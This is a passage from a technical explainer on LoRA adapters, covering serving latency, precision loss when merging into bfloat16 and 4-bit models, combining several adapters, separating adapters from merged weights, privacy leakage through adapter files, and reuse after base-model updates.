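Keeping the adapter separate typically adds less than 1% to the arithmetic for a large matrix at rank 16, but it can slow replies by far more than that. In *zFLoRA* (2025), Gowda, Song and colleagues at Samsung found that the first token took 1.3 to 2.5 times as long to appear as with the base model alone, and later tokens took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

These figures come from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, running at 16-bit precision in vLLM on one type of data-centre GPU, the NVIDIA H100. The prompts were 512 to 2,048 tokens long, and every linear layer had an adapter. The 2.5 is the worst case in that range. The effect may well be smaller for larger models, because their base multiplications take longer and the adapter's fixed overheads are a smaller share of the total time.

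Most of the delay arises because GPUs handle several small operations less efficiently than one big multiplication. Each operation has to start up and move its own data in and out of memory. LoRA turns one operation into four: computing W₀x, computing Ax, multiplying Ax by B, and adding the result to W₀x. The multiplication by B has to wait for Ax, and the addition has to wait for both W₀x and BAx. A common way to save time is to put adapters on fewer layers, but this can reduce quality, as the experiments with attention-only adapters showed.

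In another set-up, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale-QLoRA* that a separate adapter added 5.6% to the time for reading a prompt and 24% to the time for writing the reply. They used a single run with one batch arrangement and don't generalise from it. A separate adapter can slow mixture-of-experts models much more. These models' layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token, but Hugging Face's PEFT library computes the adapter's contribution for every expert. Its documentation therefore recommends merging. Dedicated servers such as vLLM handle these layers more efficiently.

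Gowda's team also designed an adapter, zFLoRA, that avoids most of the delay. It attaches each small matrix to a base matrix, so the GPU does one slightly larger multiplication instead of two. This requires putting the two halves of each adapter in different parts of the model, so a customer would have to train a zFLoRA adapter from the start and couldn't convert an existing LoRA one. The added delay was negligible on an H100 and on a Samsung phone. Accuracy was about the same as LoRA's. Both averaged 76.1% on commonsense questions with the 1-billion-weight model, and on mathematics zFLoRA scored 67.2% against LoRA's 67.8%.

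A server could also keep one merged copy and switch it between customers by subtracting one adapter and adding the next. Gowda and colleagues consider this too slow to do between live requests. Switching would also bring back the batching problem, because the copy could serve only one customer at a time.

### Where merging stops being exact

The 2 by 2 example worked because its numbers were small and simple. Real weights are usually in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only certain values, with wider gaps between larger numbers. Between 1/64 and 1/32, the range that includes 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.000122 apart.

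If a bfloat16 weight is 0.0200195 and the adapter adds 0.00005, the exact sum is 0.0200695. The next value up that bfloat16 can represent is 0.0201416. The old value is closer, so the merged weight rounds back to 0.0200195 and the change disappears. If the adapter adds 0.00007 instead, the sum is just past the midpoint and rounds up, so the weight changes by 0.000122, nearly twice the intended amount.

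Many lost changes of this size can add up to a visible difference. For example, a row of 4,096 weights, half of them 0.0200195 and half −0.0200195, gives an output of 0 when the input is 4,096 ones. An adapter that adds 0.00005 to every weight raises the output to about 0.2 if it is kept separate. If it is merged, every weight rounds back to its original value and the output is still 0. Keeping the adapter separate avoids this because A and B are stored separately from the base weights, so the server never adds a tiny number to a much larger weight.

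Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, measured this loss in a model that their company, Abacus.AI, released in November. They had trained an adapter for Nemotron-3.5, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, to stop the model making small mistakes in long programming tasks, such as repeating a step that had already failed. The adapter's median change to a weight was 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values. Only 2.6% of the weights had a change of at least half a gap, the minimum needed to survive rounding.

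Those few weights had the largest changes, and rounding moved each of them by at least a full gap. As a result, the merged change was still 34% as large as the trained one, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, but it pointed in a quite different direction, with a cosine similarity of only 0.24 to 0.28 to the trained change. Larger weights have wider gaps around them, so whether a change survives depends partly on the size of the weight it applies to, which is unrelated to how much the change matters to the task.

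An ordinary LoRA adapter that the team trained on the same data kept the same share of its change when merged, and lost most of its benchmark gains. This is probably an extreme case. Sandha's team deliberately kept the change small because versions that moved further from the base solved fewer programming tasks. Merging preserves a greater share of larger changes. That share was 7% after five training steps, 34% after 100 and 38% after 158. Adapters that customers train at the usual high learning rates probably lose much less.

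A merged model may not behave like the one the customer tested before merging, so the simplest precaution is to rerun the tests on the merged file. If the results are worse, the customer can keep the adapter separate or store the merged weights in 32 bits, which doubles the file size.

### Merging with a 4-bit base

Rounding is a much bigger problem when the base is quantized to 4 bits. A customer who trains with QLoRA fits the adapter to the 4-bit weights, Q(W₀), but may want to merge it into the original 16-bit weights, W₀. The merged model is then W₀ + (α/r)BA, whereas the customer trained Q(W₀) + (α/r)BA. The two differ by the quantization error, W₀ − Q(W₀).

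This matters because part of what the adapter learned may be a correction for that error. Suppose quantization rounded a weight from 0.30 down to 0.25 and the adapter raises it by 0.07, of which 0.05 makes up for the rounding and 0.02 serves the task. Added to the original weight, the same adapter gives 0.37 instead of the intended 0.32. A low-rank adapter can't correct every weight separately, so it should correct less of the error than in this example. But some training methods encourage the correction. LoftQ, an option in Hugging Face's library, sets the starting values of A and B to cancel as much of the quantization error as possible.

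The accuracy loss in practice is uncertain. The safe choice is to convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and merge the adapter into those. That reproduces the model the customer trained, apart from 16-bit rounding, but the file is about four times the size of the 4-bit one.

Many customers with a 4-bit base model want the merged model to be in 4 bits too. The usual method is to convert the weights to 16 bits, add the adapter and quantize again, but this last step can round away the adapter's changes. In NVFP4 and MXFP4, two recent 4-bit formats, each weight is a value from a short list (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives) multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 16 or 32 weights. If the scale is 0.01, the nearest values to a weight of 0.02 are 0.015 and 0.03. The adapter has to change that weight by at least 0.0025 to have any effect on it, about 40 times the change required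 in bfloat16.

Li and colleagues at the computing company Crusoe tried this on four models. One of their tests was Banking77, in which a model sorts bank customers' questions by what the customer wants. The table gives the percentage each model got right.

| Model and format | Base alone | Adapter kept separate | After adding and re-quantizing | Scale-QLoRA, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 | 93.7 |
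| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 | 93.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

Re-quantizing the merged weights erased about 85% of the improvement from fine-tuning in the Llama model and all of it in the Qwen model. This is worse than adding random errors to the adapter. The base weights are already values that the 4-bit format can hold, and the adapter moves them only slightly, so the closest 4-bit model to the merged weights is usually the base. Li's team found that this was true of 99.4% of the 140,000 blocks they checked. A more accurate rounding method therefore doesn't help, because it returns the weights to their base values more reliably. Two such methods did no better than simple rounding.

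GPTQ did much better, with 91.5% on the Llama model. It runs sample text through the model and adjusts some weights to make up for rounding errors in others. The goal is to preserve each layer's outputs rather than the individual weights. The customer needs suitable sample text, and in mixture-of-experts models some experts may receive too little of it.

It isn't clear why the two MXFP4 models lost so little. They are far larger than the other two and come from different developers, so the format may not be the reason. Li's team tested the format's block size and scale precision separately, and neither explained the difference. The rounding method predicted the loss better.

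Sandha's team saw a similar loss when they merged their adapter into NVIDIA's compressed version of Nemotron-3.5, which mixes 8-bit and 4-bit weights. The merge lost 93% of the adapter's change, and no stored value changed in the 4-bit part of the model.

### Training with the merge in mind

A merge loses nothing if the adapter can only make changes that the storage format can hold. *QA-LoRA* (2023) introduced an early version of this for integer formats, where each weight equals a stored integer times a scale, plus an offset. Each group of weights shares one scale and one offset. QA-LoRA's adapter adds the same amount to every weight in a group, so the merge only needs to change the offset. But the adapter can't adjust weights within a group individually.

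*LoTA-QAF* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction. Its A and B contain only −1, 0 and 1, so every entry of BA is a whole number. The merge raises the stored integer by one where the entry is above a chosen threshold and lowers it by one where the entry is below the negative of that threshold. The average of what remains goes into the offset.

The LoTA-QAF paper tested the method on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, quantized to 4 bits. On school mathematics problems, LoTA-QAF scored 87.0% and QA-LoRA 84.3%, while an ordinary 16-bit adapter beside the same base scored 90.1%. On writing database queries, they scored 78.5%, 77.7% and 82.9% respectively. The merge is lossless, but the restricted adapter learns less. The merged model did, however, run 1.7 to 2.0 times as fast as the one with a separate adapter.

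A different approach leaves A and B unrestricted and rounds the merged weights at every training step. The forward pass uses the rounded weights, so the loss reflects the model that the customer will run. Rounding would normally make the gradient zero, because a tiny change in A or B usually leaves the rounded weights unchanged. The training program therefore computes the gradient as if no rounding had taken place.

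Sandha's team used this method for the model they released. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming and other command-line work, rose from 60.7 to 69.1. Rounding still removed about two thirds of the adapter's change, but training had favored changes whose surviving part was useful, whereas the ordinary adapter had relied on parts that rounding removed. In one run that used the same learning rate for every format, no stored value in the 4-bit matrices had changed after 105 steps, even though A and B kept growing. The team now sets learning rates according to the format.

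Li and colleagues found that training on rounded weights kept the accuracy lost in merging to 0.2 percentage points or less on all four of their models. But any program that later quantizes the merged weights must round them the same way. Differences between ordinary rounding programs lowered accuracy by about a percentage point. A rule that always rounds towards zero reduced accuracy to near 0%, though the team doesn't know of any deployed program that does this.

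Their own method, Scale-QLoRA, avoids this dependence by leaving the 4-bit values unchanged. Its adapter is a low-rank correction to the block scales, which training rounds to the scales' own 8-bit format at every step. Merging just writes the new scales into the file. In the table above, the merged Scale-QLoRA models did about as well as those with an ordinary separate adapter. Each training step on the 8-billion-weight model was 3.9 times as fast as with the method that rounds every weight.

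Because the 4-bit values make up about 90% of the file and never change, merged models for different customers can share them. For four tasks, this cut storage to a third of what four independent copies would need, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that one base with separate adapters takes no more space. Scale-QLoRA also has an unsolved stability problem. On a database-query test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, two apparently normal training runs ended nearly 20 points apart. For now, the method looks better suited to sorting and labelling than to writing code.

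### Several adapters in one base

A company with adapters for several tasks may want to merge all of them into one model, so that nobody has to choose an adapter for each request. With two adapters, and leaving out the scaling factors, the merged matrix is W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, explain what goes wrong by following an input h₁ from the first task through this matrix. The output is:

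(W₀ + B₁A₁)h₁ + B₂A₂h₁

The first term is what the first adapter would produce by itself. The second is an unwanted shift from an adapter trained on other inputs. In the earlier 2 by 2 example, the input (3, 1) gave (8, 14). If a second adapter has the row A₂ = (1, 1), the column B₂ = (1, 0) and a scaling factor of 1, it adds 4 to the first output, giving (12, 14). If A₂ is (1, −3) instead, A₂ times the input is 0 and the second adapter doesn't change the output. Interference therefore depends on the inputs as well as the weights. It doesn't arise when a server keeps the adapters separate, even in a mixed batch, because each request passes through only its own adapter.

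Merging several adapters into one base can severely reduce performance. Zhang and Zhou trained a separate RoBERTa-large adapter for each of eight language-understanding tasks, and the average score was 88.1. When they added all eight adapters to one base, the average fell to 70.0, and the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 68.8 to 18.6.

To fix this, they initialize A for each task, before training, with values that respond as little as possible to typical inputs from the other tasks. This raised the merged average to 76.6 and barely affected the separate adapters. The method needs some data from every task before training starts, so it can't fix adapters that already exist.

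Other methods merge adapters that are already trained. Many build on TIES, an older merging rule that discards the smallest changes. If some of the remaining changes increase a weight and others decrease it, TIES keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. Researchers often score these methods by dividing the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of that task's own adapter, so 100% means merging lost no accuracy.

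*PGSB* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) argues that TIES compares adapters in the wrong coordinates. TIES looks at one weight at a time, although an adapter's changes run along directions that involve many weights. The paper's method finds a set of directions that the adapters share, aligns it with the base weights and applies TIES in those coordinates. On Llama 3 8B with six tasks, this raised the average from 91.1% to 93.7%. On eight image-recognition tasks with a different model, it rose further, from 64.0% to 72.3%, but the merged model still lost more than a quarter of the separate adapters' accuracy.

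Cao, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Negative Module Pruning for Better LoRA Merging*, recovered more on the same kind of language tasks by leaving out parts of the adapters. They found that removing one adapter's contribution to a single layer sometimes improved the merged model. But removing every part that looked harmful on its own lowered accuracy to 55.8%, because the effect of each part depends on which others remain. They therefore used a search program that tries many combinations, tests each on examples from all the tasks and concentrates on variations of the best ones. Combined with TIES, this raised the average from 90.0% to 96.4%. The search runs only once and doesn't slow the finished model, but it needs labelled examples for every task.

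These language results probably overstate how well merging works in general. All six tasks involve judging whether one piece of text follows from or answers another, so the adapters have a lot in common, and even plain addition keeps about 90% of their accuracy. A company that merges an adapter for support replies with one for database queries could lose much more accuracy. If it still has the training data for both, it can avoid the problem by training one adapter on the combined examples, though it will have to retrain that adapter whenever either task changes.

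## Separating an adapter from the base again

Recovering the base model after adding an adapter, or the adapter from a merged model, depends on which files someone has kept.

| What is still available | How to separate the two | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base and adapter, not merged | Detach the adapter | Exact base and exact adapter |
| Merged model and adapter | Subtract (α/r)BA | The base, apart from rounding |
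| Merged model and base | Subtract W₀ | The update that survived merging, as a new pair of small matrices |
| Merged model only | No general method | Neither |

### Detaching an adapter

An adapter that runs beside the base never changes W₀, either in training or in use. Removing the adapter removes the term (α/r)BAx, so each layer outputs W₀x again and the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. The model regains any refusals of harmful requests that the adapter had weakened, and it loses everything it learned about the customer's task.

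A server that detaches an adapter partway through a conversation may also have to discard stored results. Servers keep some of each layer's results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. If the adapter was on when those results were computed, they still reflect its influence, and the base has to process the earlier text again. A variant called Activated LoRA avoids this by switching the adapter on only when a chosen sequence of tokens appears. The base alone processes everything before that point, so the base and the adapted model can share those results. This kind of adapter can't be merged into the base, because merged weights apply to every token.

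Some training options change more than A and B. Hugging Face's PEFT library lets customers also train the biases, constants that some layers add to their outputs. The library's LoRA guide warns that switching the adapter off then doesn't restore the original model, because the biases belong to the base.

Adapters trained with PiSSA, a version of LoRA, are harder to separate because PiSSA moves the strongest components of the base weights W₀ into the starting matrices, A₀ and B₀, and freezes what remains. If the customer detaches the trained adapter, the remaining model lacks those components and is probably useless. Attaching the adapter to a fresh copy of the base doesn't work either, because those components then count twice. PEFT can fix this by computing the real update, BA − B₀A₀ (leaving out the scaling factor), and saving it as an ordinary adapter for the original base. This requires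 the starting matrices, and the converted adapter can have up to twice the rank.

### Subtracting a merged adapter

A customer who has merged an adapter but still has A and B can reverse the addition:

W₀ = W′ − (α/r)BA

In the earlier 2 by 2 example, the merged matrix W′ has rows (3, −1) and (5, −1), and the scaled product has rows (1, −1) and (4, −4). Subtracting the scaled product from W′ gives W₀, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3).

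The update has to be subtracted with the same scaling factor used in the merge, which isn't always α/r. Rank-stabilised LoRA, an optional variant, uses α/√r. With an α of 32 and a rank of 16, the factor is then 8 instead of 2, so a customer who subtracted with 2 would remove only a quarter of the update. PEFT saves a settings file with each adapter, and the customer should keep it along with the adapter weights.

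Even with the right factor, rounding can prevent exact recovery. Suppose a bfloat16 weight is 0.0311279 and the adapter adds 0.0003. The sum is 0.0314279, which rounds to 0.0314941 in bfloat16. Subtracting 0.0003 gives 0.0311941, which rounds to 0.03125, one bfloat16 step above the original weight.

This happens because the gap between neighbouring values doubles at 0.03125, from 0.000122 to 0.000244. Merging pushed the weight past that point, where rounding moved it by 0.000066. That is more than half of the smaller gap, so the subtraction gave a result closer to a neighbouring value than to the original. A weight that stays in a range with even gaps normally comes back exactly, even if rounding erased its change completely during the merge.

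Weights near zero are the most vulnerable to rounding error, because even a modest update can move them into a range where the gaps between representable values are much wider. If a weight is 0.00001 and the adapter adds 0.02, the merged value is rounded to 0.0200195, and subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.0000195, almost twice the original. These errors are tiny in absolute terms, and merging and unmerging once probably doesn't visibly change the model's answers. But if a server kept one merged copy and switched it between customers hundreds of times, its weights could gradually drift from the base.

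PEFT has two merge functions. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, `merge_adapter` keeps a copy of the adapter in memory, which `unmerge_adapter` needs later, while `merge_and_unload` doesn't. Neither keeps a copy of the original base weights. *Decrease memory usage of merge_and_unload* (snarayan21, 2024) restored an earlier behaviour in which merging overwrites the old weights to save memory. Unmerging therefore has to subtract the adapter's contribution from the merged weights, and the result may not match the original weights exactly because of rounding.

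The simplest solution is to keep the original base weights on disk and reload them when needed. A customer using open weights could instead download them again, but only if they know the exact version and it is still available.

### Recovering an update from the merged weights and the base

If the adapter is gone but the base is available, the customer can subtract the base from the merged model:

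W′ − W₀ = (α/r)BA

The result is the whole update, but as a matrix the size of W₀. The customer can turn it back into two small matrices with singular value decomposition, the split into rank-1 pieces that Shuttleworth and colleagues used to find intruder dimensions. For an adapter of rank 16, at most 16 pieces have a strength above zero. The customer multiplies each piece's output direction u and input direction v by the square root of its strength, then uses the u's as the columns of B and the v's as the rows of A. The new adapter's scaling factor is 1, because the update already includes the old one.

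For the 2 by 2 example, the update has rows (1, −1) and (4, −4). The decomposition gives one piece with a strength of about 5.83. The new B is about (0.59, 2.34) and the new A is about (1.71, −1.71). The original B and A were (0.5, 2) and (1, −1), with a scaling factor of 2, but both pairs produce the same update and so the same answers.

The original A and B can't be recovered from the update, because many pairs have the same product. For any invertible r by r matrix M:

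BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

Replacing B with BM and A with M⁻¹A leaves the product BA unchanged, because M and its inverse cancel out. At rank 1, M is a single number, so this could mean doubling B and halving A. At higher ranks, M can also mix the columns of B, as long as M⁻¹ undoes the mixing in A. *TrustErase* (2026) uses this freedom to explain why attackers fail to recover a private r by r matrix that its method places between the two factors. The published adapter is consistent with too many possible values of that matrix.

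The new pair works just as well as the original for serving. Further training may go slightly differently because, as Tastan and colleagues pointed out, an optimiser's next step depends on how the product is split between A and B. Anyone checking whether two adapters are the same has to compare the products, since two adapters that do the same thing can have completely different A and B.

Subtracting the base recovers only the change that survived the merge. When Sandha's team merged an adapter into bfloat16, most of the weights kept their old values and the rest moved too far. The difference between the merged model and the base would include these rounding errors, which generally don't have a low rank. Keeping only the r largest components of this difference removes some of the errors, but it can't reliably restore what rounding erased. After a 4-bit merge like the one that left Li's Qwen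 model no better than its base, there would be almost nothing to recover.

The customer also has to subtract the right version of the base. If someone converted a 4-bit base back to 16 bits and merged the adapter into that, subtracting the original 16-bit weights would give the update plus the whole quantization error.

### When only the merged weights remain

Without the base or the adapter, the merged matrix can't be separated uniquely, because W′ = W₀ + (α/r)BA is one equation with two unknowns, the base W₀ and the update (α/r)BA. The merged matrix with rows (3, −1) and (5, −1) could be the base from the example plus its update, or a base with rows (2, −2) and (5, −1) plus an update with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Both updates have rank 1, so knowing the rank doesn't help. Subtracting any rank-r matrix from W′ gives another possible base. Intruder dimensions don't help either, since identifying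 one requires comparing the merged matrix with the original.

This answer applies to a single merged model with no other information, but *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) reports recovering base weights from several merged models that share a base.

Customers who started from open weights can usually identify the base, download it again and subtract it from the merged model. If the base was closed, only the provider can do this. A customer who still has the training data can also train a new adapter, which is often easier than reconstructing a badly rounded one.

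### Extracting an adapter from a fully fine-tuned model

Subtraction also works for models made by full fine-tuning. A company might have several old ones and want to serve them all from one base. The difference between each model and the base usually has many more than 16 or 32 pieces of significant strength, but an adapter of rank r can hold only r of them. Keeping the strongest r gives the closest approximation possible at that rank, if the error is measured as the sum of squared differences.

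Vasani, FitzGerald and colleagues (2025), in *PHLoRA*, tried this on three sizes of Nova, Amazon's family of models. They measured the "preserved energy" of each update, which is the sum of the squares of the singular values kept, divided by the sum of the squares of all of them. The adapters preserved 35 to 44% of the energy at rank 32, 41 to 52% at rank 64, and 68 to 78% at rank 512. If E is the preserved share, the error is √(1 − E) of the size of the full update, so an adapter that preserves 42% of the energy has an error of 76%, not 58%. Even at rank 512, the error is about half the size of the full update.

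Scores on the trained tasks held up much better than this. The table shows results for Nova Pro, the largest of the three models, on questions about financial reports (TAT-QA) and on extracting medical information from text (MKFE).

| Version | Energy preserved, TAT-QA | Exact answers, TAT-QA | Energy preserved, MKFE | Key overlap, MKFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 0% | – | 50.0% |
| Rank 32 | 42% | 55.2% | 36% | 100.0% |
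| Rank 64 | 50% | 58.0% | 43% | 100.0% |
| Rank 512 | 75% | 61.0% | 68% | 50.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 62.5% | 100% | 99.5% |

On TAT-QA, the share of exact answers rises with the extracted adapter's rank, while a more lenient accuracy score barely changes, from 88.0% at rank 32 to 89.4% for full fine-tuning. An adapter trained directly at rank 32 gave 54.0% exact answers, so extraction did no worse than direct training. On several other tests, the extracted adapters did slightly better than the models they came from.

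This is probably partly because the tasks were easy to learn. The test prompts gave no formatting instructions, which is why the base scored zero on TAT-QA. Much of the improvement must have come from learning what an answer should look like, which may need only a few strong directions. The tests used moderately sized supervised datasets, so models trained on harder material or by reinforcement learning could lose more.

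The MKFE score at rank 512 is strange because that adapter is closer to the full update than the rank-64 one, yet it scored no better than the base. Vasani and colleagues don't explain the result, and it could come from a fault in one run. They warn that preserved energy is not a reliable guide for choosing a rank and that each adapter needs testing.

A very high rank would also defeat the purpose of keeping the adapter small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 512 has a quarter as many values as the matrix, compared with 1.6% at rank 32. Full fine-tuning may have changed the biases too, and A and B can't represent those changes. PEFT has an option that adds a bias to the adapter for this.

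### Dependence on the base and on earlier training

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* states that a saved adapter doesn't include the base model. The file contains only corrections to the outputs of the base's layers, so it can't produce text by itself. Attaching it to a different base causes other problems.

The meaning of "the base" can also change after several rounds of training. Microsoft offers "continuous fine-tuning" for OpenAI's models, in which a customer takes a model it has already fine-tuned and trains it further on new examples. Microsoft's guide doesn't specify whether the service merges the earlier adapter into the weights or keeps training the same adapter.

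If a service or customer merges the earlier adapter before training a new one, the second round starts from W₀ + B₁A₁ (leaving out the scaling factors). Detaching the new adapter restores the model from the first round, including any loss of refusals that round caused. Restoring the provider's model also requires removing B₁A₁. Someone who subtracts W₀ from the final merged model gets the sum of both updates, with a rank of up to r₁ + r₂, and can't tell from the sum alone which part came from which round.

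People sometimes deliberately merge an adapter into the base between rounds of training. PEFT's guide recommends this for MiCA, a version of LoRA intended mainly for teaching a pretrained-only model about a new field. The customer merges the finished adapter and then trains the result to follow instructions. Anyone who works this way should keep the original base and every adapter, and record the merge order.

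### Traces of customer data in an adapter

Detaching an adapter removes the customer's training from the base, but the adapter file still holds it, so anyone who obtains the file may be able to learn something about the training data.

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) tests whether a simple classifier can identify the subject of an adapter's training data. Rane trained 36 adapters for a small Qwen model on 18 public datasets in five areas: medicine, programming, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. She trained the classifier on the adapters for 17 of the datasets and tested it on those for the remaining one, where random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 61% of the time when it used the model's internal activations and 64% when it used only the model's answers to neutral prompts, such as a request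 to describe a morning routine. Users can see a model's answers, so keeping the adapter on a provider's server doesn't necessarily hide the general subject of the training data from them. This matters little to a customer whose product is openly about that subject.

Simple statistics of the adapter's weights, computed without running the model, gave 42%. Rane doesn't treat that result as established because there were so few datasets. The statistics covered the size and strength of the updates but not their directions, which may well hold more information. On an easier task, where the classifier had already seen other adapters from the same dataset, these statistics were enough for it to identify the exact dataset every time. This still worked for new adapters that Rane trained on fresh samples, most of which barely overlapped with the old ones.

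A more serious concern is membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. It could reveal, for example, that a hospital's training data included a certain patient's notes. A model usually has a lower loss on text it was trained on, so an unusually low loss is evidence of membership. This evidence is weak by itself because some text is easy to predict anyway.

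Ran, He and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA-Leak* that LoRA is vulnerable to membership inference, although earlier research had suggested it was safe because it trains so few values. It is vulnerable partly because an attacker can use the base model for comparison. If the loss on a record is much lower with the adapter than without it, the customer's training data probably included that record. The base is normally easy to identify, since an adapter is useless without it and the accompanying files usually name it.

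Ran's team trained adapters for three older models on news articles, chat conversations and medical exam questions, and tested whether fifteen methods could tell 512 training examples from 512 others. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training example above a random outsider, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Llama-2 7B after three epochs on the medical questions, the best method scored 0.689 without using the base model and 0.775 using it. After ten epochs, the best scores approached 1. An AUC of 0.775 is too high for a customer to treat the adapter as anonymous, even though it can't prove that one named person's record was in the data.

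These methods need the weights, or at least the model's exact probabilities. Adapters published online are therefore most at risk, followed by adapters that an app sends to users' devices. Outsiders who see only the text of a hosted model's answers can't use these methods, although the provider could.

Training for fewer epochs reduces the risk, and the Baseten experiments suggest that about two are enough for quality. Dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step, also helped by making individual examples harder to memorise. Using a dropout rate of 95%, Ran and colleagues reduced the best score by up to 0.154 with little effect on the model's performance. Putting adapters on only one of the MLP matrices in each layer, and on none of the attention matrices, reduced it further in one test, from 0.765 to 0.585, with slightly worse predictions. But that conflicts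 with the usual advice to adapt every layer, and a customer with a difficult task may not want to give up the capacity.

None of these measures removes a record after training. The adapter, its saved checkpoints and any merged copies may all still carry traces of a person's data after a customer deletes the training file. If the customer has to erase that data, the reliable method is to delete those too and train a new adapter on the original base without that person's records.

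## Why an adapter is tied to one version of the base

An adapter is a set of corrections to one set of weights, and providers replace their models often. A generation change alters the model's layers, dimensions or vocabulary, so the old adapter may not load. If the provider changes only the weights, which is called a refresh, the adapter loads without an error but may work worse. Customers can train a new adapter on the original base only while that base is still available.

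### When the old adapter doesn't fit

An adapter file labels each A and B with the name and layer of the base matrix it belongs to. The loading software looks for a matrix in the new model with the same label and dimensions. If A has 4,096 columns and the new layer's input x has 5,120 numbers, the product Ax is undefined.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a study of personalised models on phones, compares the configurations of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B and shows how much can change between versions. The old model has 28 layers, all with standard attention. The new one has 24, and 18 of those use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of looking back at every token. Linear attention uses different matrices, so the old adapter's attention matrices have nothing to attach to in those 18 layers. The adapter's matrices for layers 25 to 28 also have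 no corresponding layers in the new model.

The MLP matrices kept their dimensions, so a customer could copy that part of the adapter. But the tenth layer of a 24-layer model probably doesn't serve exactly the same function as the tenth layer of a 28-layer model.

The vocabulary also grew from 151,936 tokens to 248,320, so the new model splits the same sentence into different tokens and starts its calculations from different numbers. The larger vocabulary wouldn't prevent an ordinary adapter from loading, because the dimensions of the matrices inside the layers don't depend on the number of tokens. But if a customer also trained the weights that represent each token, those weights wouldn't fit the new model, because they have one row for each token in the old vocabulary.

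Chen and colleagues tried moving an adapter from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to its successor, Phi-4-mini. Both models have 32 layers of the same width, but Phi-4-mini arranges its attention differently and has a vocabulary six times as large. Three kinds of matrix kept their shape, so the team copied the old adapter's values for those and left out the rest. On a test of predicting which tag a person would give a film, the copied values changed only 107 of the new base's 2,555 answers and raised its accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. An adapter trained for the new base on other people's tags did 16.8 points better.

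### When it fits but works worse

A refresh keeps the name and dimensions of every matrix, so the software still accepts the old adapter. But the adapter may now receive different inputs from the ones it was trained on. A customer's message passes through nine layers before it reaches the tenth, and the refresh may have changed the weights in all nine.

Suppose the earlier layers represent a refund request by passing x = (1, 0) to the next layer. Training has given that layer's adapter the row A = (1, 0) and the column B = (2, 0.5), with a scaling factor of 1. Ax is 1, so the adapter adds (2, 0.5) to the layer's output. After the base model is refreshed, the earlier layers represent a refund request as (0, 1) instead, so Ax is 0 and the adapter adds nothing. If the new base uses (1, 0) for messages in French, the adapter will add its refund correction to every French message.

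A complete swap like this is unlikely after a modest update. If the refund signal shifts only to (0.8, 0.6), Ax is 0.8 and the adapter adds 80% of the intended correction. But an adapter has many rows in dozens of layers, and the errors from one layer change the inputs to the next.

The correction may also be the wrong size, even if the inputs stay the same. If the old layer produced 6 where the customer's task needed 8, the adapter would have been trained to add 2. If the refreshed layer produces 8 on its own, the adapter still adds 2 and the result is 10. An update that makes the base better at the customer's task can therefore make the old adapter harmful.

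### Measurements of direct reuse

Chen and colleagues used the film-tagging test to measure the effect of a real refresh, from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Both versions have 36 layers and the same vocabulary. The test covered 19 people, each of whom had tagged 92 to 251 films, using one of 15 tags per film. The researchers trained a general adapter on films tagged by other people, as a stand-in for one a phone maker might supply. They then trained it further on three quarters of each person's films and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every film had been in a test set.

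The personal adapters scored 58.9% on the old base and 51.6% when copied to the new one. The average loss was 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 9.5), and 18 of the 19 people got worse results. The general adapter for the new base scored 44.5%, so the copied adapters kept about half the benefit of personalisation.

The model also got 23% of its formerly correct answers wrong after the refresh. Some formerly wrong answers became right, so average accuracy fell by less. Copying the old adapters to the new base caused only part of this disruption, because personal adapters retrained on the new base restored accuracy to 58.3% but still got 17% of the formerly correct answers wrong. Training is noisy enough that any new adapter will disagree with the old one on some films.

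This refresh may have degraded adapters more than most refreshes do, because it changed both the weights and the position encoding, which represents each token's position in the text.

In *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how well adapters worked after two other real updates to base models. They trained LoRA adapters for mathematics and for programming on Qwen2-7B and InternLM2-7B, then moved them unchanged to version 2.5 of each model. The results served as a baseline for a training method covered in the next section. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

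| Update and test | Old base, old adapter | New base, old adapter | New base, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school mathematics | 81.0 | 40.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen, competition mathematics | 44.1 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen, programming (HumanEval) | 62.8 | 75.6 | 75.0 |
| InternLM, school mathematics | 74.4 | 39.5 | 79.6 |
| InternLM, competition mathematics | 28.9 | 25.3 | 39.1 |
| InternLM, programming (HumanEval) | 47.6 | 59.8 | 63.4 |

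Reusing the old adapters on the new bases roughly halved the scores on school mathematics but raised those on programming. For Qwen, the old programming adapter did about as well as a new one, as the 0.6-point difference is one problem out of 164. The new bases were probably already better at programming, so the higher scores don't prove that the old adapters were still helping.

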